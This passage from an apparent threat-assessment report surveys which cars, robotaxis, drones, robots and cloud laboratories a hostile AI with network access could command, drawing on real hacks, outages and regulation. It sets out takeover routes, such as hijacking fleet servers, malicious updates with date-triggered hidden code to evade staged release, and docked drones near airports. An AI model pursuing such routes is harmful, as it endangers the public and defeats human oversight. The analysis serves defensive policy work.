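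A plant that already makes what the AI wants would be more worrying. An intruder in a robot factory could leave production alone and change only the delivery addresses, and the staff would keep the plant running because nothing on the factory floor had changed. The plan could still fail if a customer complained about a missing delivery or the accounts did not balance. Even a successful delivery would give the AI less than it seems, because an industrial arm arrives without a tool or a program. Before it can do anything, technicians have to bolt it down, connect it, fit a tool, build a cell around it and teach it a job, which often takes weeks.

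## Which cars, trucks, buses and tractors can be stopped or driven over a network?

A car needs no fence or fixture to do its job. It carries its own energy, and roads already reach nearly everywhere it might go. It can also do far more harm than factory and home robots. A 1.5-tonne car at 100 km/h has about 580,000 joules of kinetic energy, over 700 times as much as a loaded warehouse robot at walking pace.

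The maker's server can locate and unlock most connected cars and can sometimes stop them from starting, but these cars have no function for remote driving. Robotaxis go where their fleet server sends them but steer and brake themselves. An intruder could stop either kind of vehicle more easily than drive it. To make many ordinary cars drive dangerously, an intruder would probably need to send them a malicious software update, which is possible but would have to get past several safeguards.

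### Four degrees of remote control

| Degree | What a remote command can do | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and unlocking | Report the vehicle's position, open its doors, sound its horn | Most new cars with a built-in modem |
| Immobilising | Keep the vehicle from starting, or cut its engine power | Many cars, some tractors, cars with a lender's cut-off device |
| Changing software | Alter how the vehicle's computers behave | Vehicles that accept over-the-air updates |
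| Steering | Move the vehicle along a chosen path | Some robotaxis, at low speed |

Some private cars can also leave a parking space on a command from the owner's phone, but only slowly and with the phone nearby. The ability to change a vehicle's software would matter most to a hostile AI, because new software might add a function that the maker left out.

### From the maker's server to the brakes

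When an owner taps "unlock" in her phone app, the app sends a request to the carmaker's server. The server checks that her account is linked to the car and sends a command over the mobile network to the car's modem. In many cars, the modem passes the command to a gateway, a small computer that controls which messages pass between the car's internal networks. The door controller then releases the locks.

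The engine, brakes and power steering have their own controllers. On the most common type of internal network, the CAN bus, messages carry no proof of who sent them. Much like the PLCs in a waterworks, a brake controller therefore can't easily tell an intruder's message from a genuine one. The gateway is the main safeguard, and its quality varies by model.

Many of the parts needed for remote driving are already built into cars with driver assistance. Lane-keeping assistance turns the steering with an electric motor, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. But few customers want to drive their car remotely, so makers have had no reason to write software that accepts steering commands from outside. Remote driving would also need a fast video link. According to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, a delay of 300 milliseconds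 can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time.

### What researchers did to a Jeep, a Kia and a Subaru

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee from a house near St. Louis while a reporter drove it on a highway miles away. They cut the link between the engine and the wheels, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

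The Jeep had no remote function for any of this. Miller and Valasek changed the software on a chip between the entertainment system and the internal network, which then let them send messages to the other controllers. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners the new software on USB sticks. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the traffic the attack relied on, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

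Later flaws affected more cars and were easier to exploit, but gave attackers less control over each car. In June 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found a way to command Kia cars using only the licence plate. According to Curry's *Hacking Kia*, the attack took about 30 seconds per car. Depending on the model, an attacker could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it, sound the horn and sometimes use its cameras. None of the functions Curry lists for the affected models controls steering or braking.

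That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website for Subaru employees. It gave them access to practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan, as Curry describes in *Hacking Subaru*. They could start, stop and unlock cars and see where each had been over the past year. They unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. "Stop" here probably means turning off the engine of a parked car, since neither account describes stopping one in traffic.

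Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report, and Curry says nobody had used either flaw maliciously. He is more worried about the broad access that ordinary employees have by design. A hostile AI would not need a flaw if it could take over one of those employees' accounts or deceive one of them.

Equipment that other companies add to trucks is another weak point. US rules require most long-haul trucks to carry an electronic device that records driving hours. In 2024, researchers at Colorado State University took over one such device by radio from a nearby car and made a moving truck slow down. To repeat this, an AI with only network access would need to control a device within radio range of the truck.

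### Tractors, buses and cars that would not start

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. According to press reports, some of it was taken about 1,100 km to Chechnya, where it would not start because someone had locked it remotely. The reports relied on an unnamed local source, so the details are uncertain. If the reports are right, a dealer or maker can disable a large machine in another country. An intruder with the same access could disable combine harvesters during the few weeks when farms need them.

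In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a car dealer in Austin, Texas, logged in to the system the dealer used to immobilise the cars of customers who had missed payments. He disabled more than 100 cars and set off some of their horns. The customers could not start their cars until the dealer found the cause.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a remote stop on a city bus, but the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter investigated whether it was possible in 2025. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how Ruter tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. Only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and Yutong had access to its battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory"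 stop the bus or make it unusable.

Yutong disputes this. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Yutong describes what it does, while Ruter describes what the connection would allow. An intruder on Yutong's servers would not have to follow Yutong's policy.

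Ruter has over 100 Yutong buses and says nobody can drive them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The Danish operator Movia told Fortune the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, not just Chinese ones. Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card cuts the bus's outside connection. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It warns that buses will be harder to isolate as makers connect more of their systems to each other.

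### Who drives a robotaxi?

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, and a single company controls each fleet. Waymo, the largest US operator, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars are in the San Francisco area and more than 900 are in Los Angeles, which together is about half the fleet (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

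Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had over 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, China, in early 2026, though AFP reported only "more than 500". There seems to be no reliable current count of Tesla's robotaxis, some of which have run with an employee on board and others without.

All these companies employ remote staff, who usually give the car guidance rather than drive it. For example, if the software can't tell whether a lane is closed, the car slows or stops and sends a question to a worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. The software still controls the steering and braking. Markey's office asked seven US companies about this and found one clear exception, Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, a US-based team that handles crashes can move a stopped car,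 according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is probably true when a car's sensors can plainly detect the danger, but US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. An intruder posing as remote staff could presumably mislead cars in the same way when they sent requests for help, but would have little control over where a car went next.

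The fleet server has more control, because it gives each car its destination. Ordinary customers can also choose where the cars go by ordering rides. In 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time as a prank, and the cars came. An AI with enough accounts could do the same without breaking into anything, at least until Waymo noticed. It could also send a parcel across a city by robotaxi if one person loaded it and another took it out. The AI would then be directing a limited kind of physical work, but a courier could also deliver the parcel and carry it upstairs.

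### What happened when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

An accident has already stalled driverless cars in a city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

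According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's regulator, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Requests began to pile up at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves about 60 that people had to clear by hand. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews moved a car.

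These numbers come from a company that benefits from looking harmless to its regulator, and they don't isolate the robotaxis' effect. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, and the dark traffic signals would have jammed the streets anyway. The shortage of remote staff is clearer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that its cars send fewer.

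Wuhan is a clearer example because nothing else had gone wrong in the city. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that there were rear-end collisions and that some emergency-call functions did not work.

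The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. According to a July 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, as they were programmed to do in that situation. That would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but it is not an official finding. The US companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over when they lose contact.

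If the commentary is right, an attacker could stop such a fleet by cutting it off from its server, without sending any commands to the cars. The designers chose "off" as the safe state, as with the pump in a waterworks, but stopping in a fast lane isn't very safe. A draft Chinese standard, finished in June, would require cars that lose their connection to cope using only their onboard systems.

The immediate harm in both cities was an evening of bad traffic, but it could be much worse if an attacker chose the time and place. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. San Francisco's 1,200 robotaxis are spread over more than 860 km², but an intruder on the fleet server could send them to a few bridges and hospital entrances before stopping them. Clearing them might be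 slow because crews may have to move them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others.

People would eventually clear the roads, but the fleet might then be out of use for a long time. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended 100 days later, and most of its cars stood under covers in remote car parks. China began to authorise robotaxis again only in July, after a pause of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The cars also depend on staffed depots for charging. In San Francisco, Waymo began to call cars back at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power.

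### A malicious update to many moving cars

The largest plausible harm would come from a software update that makes many cars dangerous at once. Suppose an intruder gets such an update onto a million US cars. The average car is in use for roughly an hour a day, so about 40,000 of them would be moving at a typical moment and perhaps 100,000 at rush hour. If they only lost engine power, most drivers could coast to the side of the road, and the result would resemble Wuhan on a much larger scale. If the update interfered with brakes or steering, nobody knows what share of the cars would crash fatally. Assuming 1% of the 100,000 for illustration, at least 1,000 people would die in a few minutes, compared with about 100 on US roads on an average day.

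In October 2025, a faulty update from Stellantis, which owns Jeep, made some hybrid Wranglers lose power while people were driving them, including on highways. Their brakes and steering kept working, and Stellantis sent out a fix within days.

Code signing is the first obstacle for an attacker. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the car rejects any update whose signature does not match. So an intruder who controls only the update server cannot install his own software if the key is stored elsewhere. But signing does not help if he alters the software before the maker signs it. Intruders did this to the US software company SolarWinds in 2020, and about 18,000 customers downloaded the altered product.

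Staged release, in which a maker updates a small share of its cars first, limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. In November 2023, the carmaker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, which disabled the main screens in some cars. It cancelled the release before most of its cars had installed the update. An attacker could avoid early detection by writing software that works normally until a set date. The maker would have to find the hidden code by inspecting the software, since test drives before that date would show nothing wrong.

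The best protection for people in the car is probably that the brakes are partly separate from other systems. In most cars, the pedal can still push fluid to the brakes if the electronics fail, and the steering wheel has a mechanical link to the front wheels, though Tesla's Cybertruck has no such link. However, the anti-lock system can reduce brake pressure, and some makers can change its software remotely. In 2018, Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by about 6 metres with an over-the-air update.

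A malicious update that stops many cars of one make therefore seems quite plausible. An update that causes thousands of crashes is much less likely, because the attacker would need undetected access to the maker's development systems and detailed knowledge of how each model brakes and steers. Driving ordinary cars into chosen targets, as in the attack on a port that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, would be harder still, because the hijacked software would have to drive about as well as a robotaxi.

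### What the law requires

European rules cover most of these safeguards. The EU has applied UN Regulation 155 to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. It requires makers to assess the risk of cyberattack for each model, including attacks through their own servers, and to monitor vehicles after sale. An authority must approve the maker's security process before the maker can sell the model. A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires makers to protect updates from tampering and ensure that installing them doesn't endanger anyone. Neither rule appears to require staged release, and older vehicles can stay on the road without meeting either one.

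The United States has no equivalent. Its road safety agency publishes voluntary advice on vehicle cybersecurity and can seek a recall once it finds a safety defect, as happened with the Jeep. Markey's office notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance for robotaxis. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans certain Chinese and Russian software in connected cars starting with model year 2027, and certain hardware starting with model year 2030. The rule covers passenger cars but not heavy trucks or buses, and it sets no security standard for software from anywhere else.

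Regulation 155 doesn't cover farm tractors either. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act should cover them from December 2027, under the same general requirements as solar inverters.

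## What could be done with drones that already exist?

Drones can reach places that no road leads to, but most carry only a camera and have to land within an hour. Millions of drones exist, though nearly all are on the ground at any given moment. Most fly on a short-range radio link to a nearby pilot, so a hostile AI with only network access could not command them directly. It could more easily command docked inspection drones and delivery drones, which take their missions from a server. With those, an AI could watch places, close an airport for a while or injure someone, but a person would usually have to load any cargo.

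### How many drones are there?

China's aviation register listed 3.29 million drones at the end of 2025, 51% more than a year earlier (Unmanned Airspace, *Drone flights in China rose nearly 70% in 2025 over 2024*). A separate register at the industry ministry lists over 5.29 million (China Daily, *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-25*, 2026). Factories in Guangdong province alone made 6.94 million civil drones in 2024 (*Service platform launched for low-altitude flights*, 2025), though many of those were presumably toys or exports.

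The US register is much smaller. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 drones in November 2025, including 453,635 commercial registrations and 371,334 recreational ones. The number of hobby drones is higher, because one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones and the lightest drones need none.

The best figure for agricultural drones comes from their largest maker, DJI Agriculture (2026), which says that over 600,000 of its drones are at work in more than 100 countries. A year earlier it reported 400,000, according to DroneXL (2026). The company has an interest in reporting a high number, and some older drones may no longer fly. Few are likely to be in Europe, where a ban on aerial spraying has kept most of them out for 16 years. The European Commission proposed changes to the law in December 2025.

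There seems to be no public count of delivery drones or docked drones, the two types that matter most here. Shenzhen Government Online reports that the city had opened 310 drone delivery routes by February 2026 and built more than 1,200 take-off and landing sites, so its delivery fleet probably numbers in the hundreds or thousands.

### Who can send a drone a command?

| Type | How commands reach it | Who has to be nearby | Can a server send it on a mission? |
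|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | Radio link from a handheld controller | The pilot | Usually not |
| Agricultural | Radio link from a controller at the edge of the field | A pilot, and someone to refill the tank | Usually not |
| Delivery | Mobile network or the operator's own radio links | Staff who load parcels and often swap batteries | Yes |
| Docked inspection | Internet to the dock, then radio to the drone | Nobody, for weeks at a time | Yes |
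| Small military | Radio link or a thin optical fibre | A crew, usually within a few tens of kilometres | Usually not |
| Large military | Satellite link and a closed military network | Ground crew at the base | Only from the military network |

A dock is a weatherproof box in which a drone lands and recharges. The customer draws a route and sets a time on a web page. At that time the dock opens, and the drone flies the route and returns with its pictures. Utilities, mines and police forces use docks so that nobody has to drive to the site. An intruder who took over the customer's account or the maker's server could send the drone out in the same way.

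The radio link protects other civil drones from direct commands but not from malicious software. Owners download updates through an app, so a manufacturer's server can eventually reach most of the drones the company has sold. A tampered update could stop them from taking off or make them ignore the controller on their next flight. The intruder would have to wait for each owner to install the update, charge the battery and take the drone outside.

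Mobile networks may soon replace some of the short-range links. The US government is testing them for drone flights nationwide under a waiver that runs until October 2029, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026). If pilots adopt such links widely, an outsider will be able to reach a larger share of drones, even if the total number of drones does not grow.

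### How many are in the air at once?

Chinese drones flew about 45.3 million hours in 2025. That is an average of about 5,200 in the air at any moment, or one in every 640 on the aviation register. The average registered drone flew for about 14 hours that year.

Far more drones fly at busy times. Figures from the aviation regulator's bulletin for 2024, reproduced by the investment site Webull, put the peak at 26,000 in the air at once. That was still only a little over 1% of the roughly 2 million then registered. The real shares could be somewhat higher, since the regulator's figures may miss some flights.

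Unlike a hobby drone in a cupboard, a docked drone stays charged and connected when it isn't flying. In good weather, most docked drones are probably available to whoever controls the server. A thousand of them might therefore be more useful to a hostile AI than a million hobby drones.

### One docked drone and one sprayer

The figures below are rounded and close to DJI's specifications for the Matrice 4TD, a drone that works from a dock, and the Agras T50, a sprayer. Both are assumed to fly in still air, and the docked drone is assumed to keep about a fifth of its battery in reserve.

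| | Docked inspection drone | Agricultural sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| Spare load | About 0.2 kg | 40 kg of liquid |
| Flight time | 40 minutes | 7 minutes with a full tank |
| Speed | 15 metres a second | 7 metres a second |
| Distance per flight | 36 km | About 3 km |
| Farthest point from which it can return | 10 km, the limit of the dock's radio | About 1.5 km |
| Flights before a person must change the battery or refill the tank | About 400 | 1 |

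The docked drone needs about 30 minutes to recharge, so it can make a flight every 70 minutes, or about 20 a day. Its battery is rated for roughly 400 charges. An intruder could fly it around the clock for almost three weeks before someone had to replace the battery, if the weather stayed good and nobody noticed. It would cover over 14,000 km in that time but deliver almost no parcels, because nobody is at the dock to attach them.

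The sprayer can lift 200 times as much, but it needs a crew to fly repeatedly. Two people with spare batteries, a charger and a supply of liquid might send it up every ten minutes and move 240 kg an hour. Without them, it makes one short flight and then stays on the ground. Better software reduces the need for pilots more than the need for this crew. The US aviation regulator already lets one pilot fly up to three agricultural drones at once, according to AgNavigator's *DJI drone report* (2025), but each drone still has to come back for liquid.

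Either machine could hurt someone. The docked drone weighs about 2 kg and has about 225 joules of kinetic energy at cruising speed, less than a third as much as the loaded warehouse robot described earlier. The sprayer weighs about 90 kg when full and has about 2,200 joules. It would hit much harder if it fell from a height.

A small drone can cause the most disruption by flying where it shouldn't. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport on and off for three days and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never found a drone or a pilot. An intruder who controlled a drone dock a few kilometres from a runway could presumably cause a similar closure, though the airport could reopen once someone traced the drone and unplugged the dock.

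### What stops a drone?

Most drones return to their starting point or land when they lose their control link or run low on battery. Many also have a map of no-fly zones. These limits are usually part of the same software that flies the drone, so they are not interlocks, and a malicious update could remove them. In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its own no-fly zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead.

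China has made some of these safeguards compulsory. Under standards that took effect in May 2026, a drone must not work until its owner activates it, and must continuously report its identity, position and speed to the authorities, according to China Daily. Sixth Tone reports that it must not take off if its identification system fails, and must hover, return or land if something goes wrong in flight. The position reports should help officials notice a hijacked fleet quickly. But a drone must also stop working once deactivated, and if makers handle deactivation through a central server, an intruder there might be able to ground many drones at once.

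### Millions of military drones, most of which fly once

The war in Ukraine has made small military drones more numerous than many civil types. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching live video from the drone's camera in a headset. They cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security. *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine made about 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and plans to make 7 million in 2026. It puts US output at 100,000 combat drones a year.

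Some higher figures describe what factories could make rather than what soldiers receive. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) says the industry can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) says the armed forces expected to receive 3 million in 2025.

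Russian output is much less certain. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, which implies about 4 million in 2025. TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year. Both figures come from Russia's enemy and may cover different periods, so outsiders can't estimate output much more precisely than "a few million" a year.

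These are yearly totals. Far fewer drones exist at any moment, because an attack drone usually destroys itself on its first mission. If Ukrainian forces used FPV drones as fast as they received them in 2025, they went through about 8,200 a day.

Soldiers also have to prepare a crated drone before they can use it. They carry it to a launch point within range of the target, fit a charged battery, attach and arm the warhead, and set up the antenna. An AI that took over the pilot's controls could redirect a drone that soldiers had already prepared, but it could not prepare another. Taking over the controls would itself be difficult, because a typical FPV drone takes commands only through its own crew's radio or fibre-optic cable. Larger drones depend on encrypted military networks kept separate from the public internet.

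The separation isn't complete. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. By Ukrainian accounts, pilots far away steered them over Russian mobile networks. So small attack drones can be steered over a public network if someone builds them for it. But the operation took about 18 months to prepare, and people had to smuggle the drones into Russia, hide them in trucks and drive them close to the bases.

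### What happened when Starlink failed

Ukrainian forces rely on thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed along the entire front for about two and a half hours. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that combat missions went ahead without a video feed and that crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another commander said his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio.

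Kohanets, citing SpaceX, reports that a software failure in the company's core network caused the outage. A second outage later that year lasted at least half an hour (The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations for second time*).

The drones mostly kept flying during the Starlink outage because crews near the front did not need a satellite to control them. The crews mainly lost coordination, since Starlink carries their video to commanders and other units. A hostile AI has no crew at the front, so if its only path to the drones ran through the satellites, the outage would have cut it off completely. An AI inside the network could still do damage without flying any drones. One Ukrainian platform collects video from thousands of drone crews, and an intruder there might learn where many of them are.

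### Drones that need no link

Some drones can fly part or all of the way without a link to an operator. Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones can follow a route loaded before launch. On some newer FPV drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the video. In 2025, Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind, enough for only about 1% of the FPV drones Ukraine received that year. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of FPV drones with such guidance in 2026.

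A drone that can complete its mission autonomously will keep going after defenders cut the network. But once it stops accepting commands, nobody can hijack it in flight, so a hostile AI would have to change its software or target before launch. Soldiers still have to arm and launch it, and defenders can still shoot it down. According to Just Security, small interceptor drones accounted for 70% of the Shahed attack drones that defenders stopped in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

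### Why the United States restricts foreign-made drones

In December 2025, the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which keeps those models off the American market. The decision, announced in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), rests on a finding by US security agencies. They fear that foreign drones could spy on Americans, send data abroad, give outsiders remote access or be "disabled at will via software updates". They also want the policy to help build a domestic industry that can supply the armed forces in a war. The drone maker DJI complained that the government had released none of the information behind the finding (Thubron, *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*).

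A proposal from July 2026 would go further and stop imports and sales of already approved models that the regulator considers "military-grade". The FCC (2026) includes docks in this category because they allow flights around the clock without staff, and sprayers because someone could use them to spread hazardous substances. It also includes drones of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more and drones that fly in coordinated swarms, even for light shows. The risk from sprayers depends heavily on people, because a command from a server can't change what is in the tank.

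The exception for toys fits the danger of remote control fairly well. A toy drone must weigh no more than 150 grams and have no wifi or cellular connection, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. For larger drones, the rules depend mostly on where the drone is made. Such rules make sense if a foreign government might give orders to a manufacturer, but they do much less against a hostile AI, which could break into an American company's server too.

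The restrictions also let owners keep flying the drones they already have, and owners could still do so if the FCC adopted the July proposal. The rules for new drones are still changing. In November 2026, the Pentagon opposed requests from DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, to reconsider the ban (Cole 2026, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*), and the FCC added more exemptions a day later (Dreid 2026, *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*).

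## What can automated and cloud laboratories do without a person at the bench?

A hostile AI would have to hijack most of the machines in this inventory, but cloud laboratories rent theirs to outsiders. An AI with an account could use them to carry out precise physical work that it had planned. The instruments can mix, heat and measure liquids for many hours with nobody at the bench, but they handle tiny amounts, and people still load the materials, fix faults and deal with whatever the experiment produces. Only a handful of these laboratories took outside customers in 2026.

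### One order, from request to results

A typical harmless order tests how well different mixtures produce a protein. The method, called cell-free protein synthesis, uses the protein-making machinery from inside cells without growing the cells. The DNA in the mixture determines which protein it makes. Researchers often choose one that glows green, because an instrument can measure the amount of protein by its brightness.

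Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened its Cloud Lab to anyone with a web browser in March 2026. Claudskills' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a set of ordering instructions for AI agents, lists protein tests and pictures made of fluorescent dots among the services. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said at the launch that customers who want something else can describe it in plain language to an AI program, which immediately assesses whether the equipment can do it and gives a price.

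The table follows such an order. The machine steps are Ginkgo's, and some of the staff's tasks come from other automated laboratories.

| Stage | What software and machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Check that the equipment can run the experiment, quote a price | Settle the details with the customer, question odd requests |
| Materials | Keep track of stock | Unpack the customer's samples, prepare ingredients, load them |
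| Scheduling | Give each step an instrument and a time | Write the machine instructions for each type of experiment |
| Liquid handling | Dispense ingredients into plastic plates, move the plates between instruments | Clear faults, correct equipment that someone set up wrongly |
| Incubation | Keep the plates warm, usually for about 20 hours | Usually nothing |
| Measurement | Record the brightness of each mixture | Investigate strange readings |
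| Delivery | Send the data to the customer | Throw the plates away, or pack and ship samples |

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that each instrument at Ginkgo sits on its own cart with a robot arm, and that a track carries plates between the carts. Each plate has 384 small wells, and in their experiment each well held 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water.

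Emerald Cloud Lab in Austin, Texas, relies more on people. Its software covers both manual and automated techniques, according to the company's *Transcend the LAB*, so an order can include work that robots do badly, such as handling powders. When a reporter from The Guardian toured Emerald through a telepresence robot in 2022, a few staff were following instructions on screens and loading the instruments. A customer may not know whether a robot or a person performed a given step. An AI with an Emerald account would in effect be directing human workers, who would have little reason to suspect that an AI had placed the order.

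Emerald's staff also keep the experiments running. In 2026, Emerald Cloud Lab was still hiring on-site operators who could fix code bugs, software glitches and equipment setup errors, according to its job advertisement *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III* (2026).

### Which laboratories take outside customers?

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories range from a handful to a hundred. The writer Rob Reid said on a podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred". *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay posted in March 2026, replies that scientists and start-ups can use only a few, mainly Emerald, Ginkgo and Strateos. RAND counted 15 "cloud lab organizations" worldwide in 2025, but the essay argues that most of these are companies' internal systems. The low estimate applies to an AI that wants to become a customer, though an intruder might also reach the internal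 systems.

| Laboratory | Equipment | Degree of automation | Open to outsiders in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald, Austin | Over 200 models of instrument | Robots and staff, both following software | Yes |
| Ginkgo, Boston | Over 100 carts, with over 70 instruments offered remotely | Robots move samples, staff load and unload | Yes |
| Strateos, California | Two laboratories | Robots run standard and custom experiments | Yes, but the company is changing its business |
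| Carnegie Mellon, Pittsburgh | 200 instruments | Emerald's system | Planned for schools, companies and non-profits |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | 97 instruments | Ginkgo's system | Under construction |
| University of Maryland | About 11 carts | Ginkgo's system | Planned |
| Northwestern University | Five carts | Ginkgo's system | Planned |

Most of these figures come from the operators, who want to look large, but the figures are still small next to the 5 million industrial robots in factories. Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) say that dozens of scientists use Ginkgo's laboratory every day and get their data the next day. Demand doesn't yet cover Ginkgo's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $28 million from all its business and lost $41 million.

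Emerald gave up its original site in South San Francisco for the one in Austin, as Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) announced that February. Strateos has been shifting from running its own laboratories to installing its software at clients' sites, according to the March essay.

Public money is likely to reverse this. NSF, the US government's science funding agency, has awarded $380 million to 20 teams to build a national network of automated laboratories. Some will work outside biology. Georgia Tech plans to give researchers across the country remote access to its equipment for materials and manufacturing. That equipment could eventually do more to help make machine parts than protein testing can.

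### What happened when AI directed the experiments?

In 2023, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon described Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4. It read equipment manuals, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and used the robot to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction. People moved the plates between machines. Coscientist also wrote an order to analyse a caffeine sample, which Emerald Cloud Lab ran successfully.

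OpenAI and Ginkgo later did something similar on a much larger scale. They asked GPT-5 to make the green protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the machines could not run. Ginkgo's laboratory tested the rest and sent back the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next batch. Smith and colleagues report six rounds in six months, covering 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. They also give a total of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which presumably includes tests outside the main rounds.

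The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best of $698. Mixtures that GPT-5 designed clearly worked, but three details complicate the result:

- The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which Ginkgo's staff did by hand. Mixtures generally produce more protein in tubes than in the robots' plates, because they get more oxygen.
- The largest improvement came in the fourth round. Just before it, GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper that held the record. Staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much of the gain was GPT-5's.
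- The team optimised for one protein. When they tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, only six appeared in a standard test, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

People did a lot of the work. They wrote all the machines' instructions, grew the bacteria, prepared the ingredients and loaded the plates. When early results varied too much, they diluted some ingredients and changed others that were forming solids. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, several of which were in the best mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

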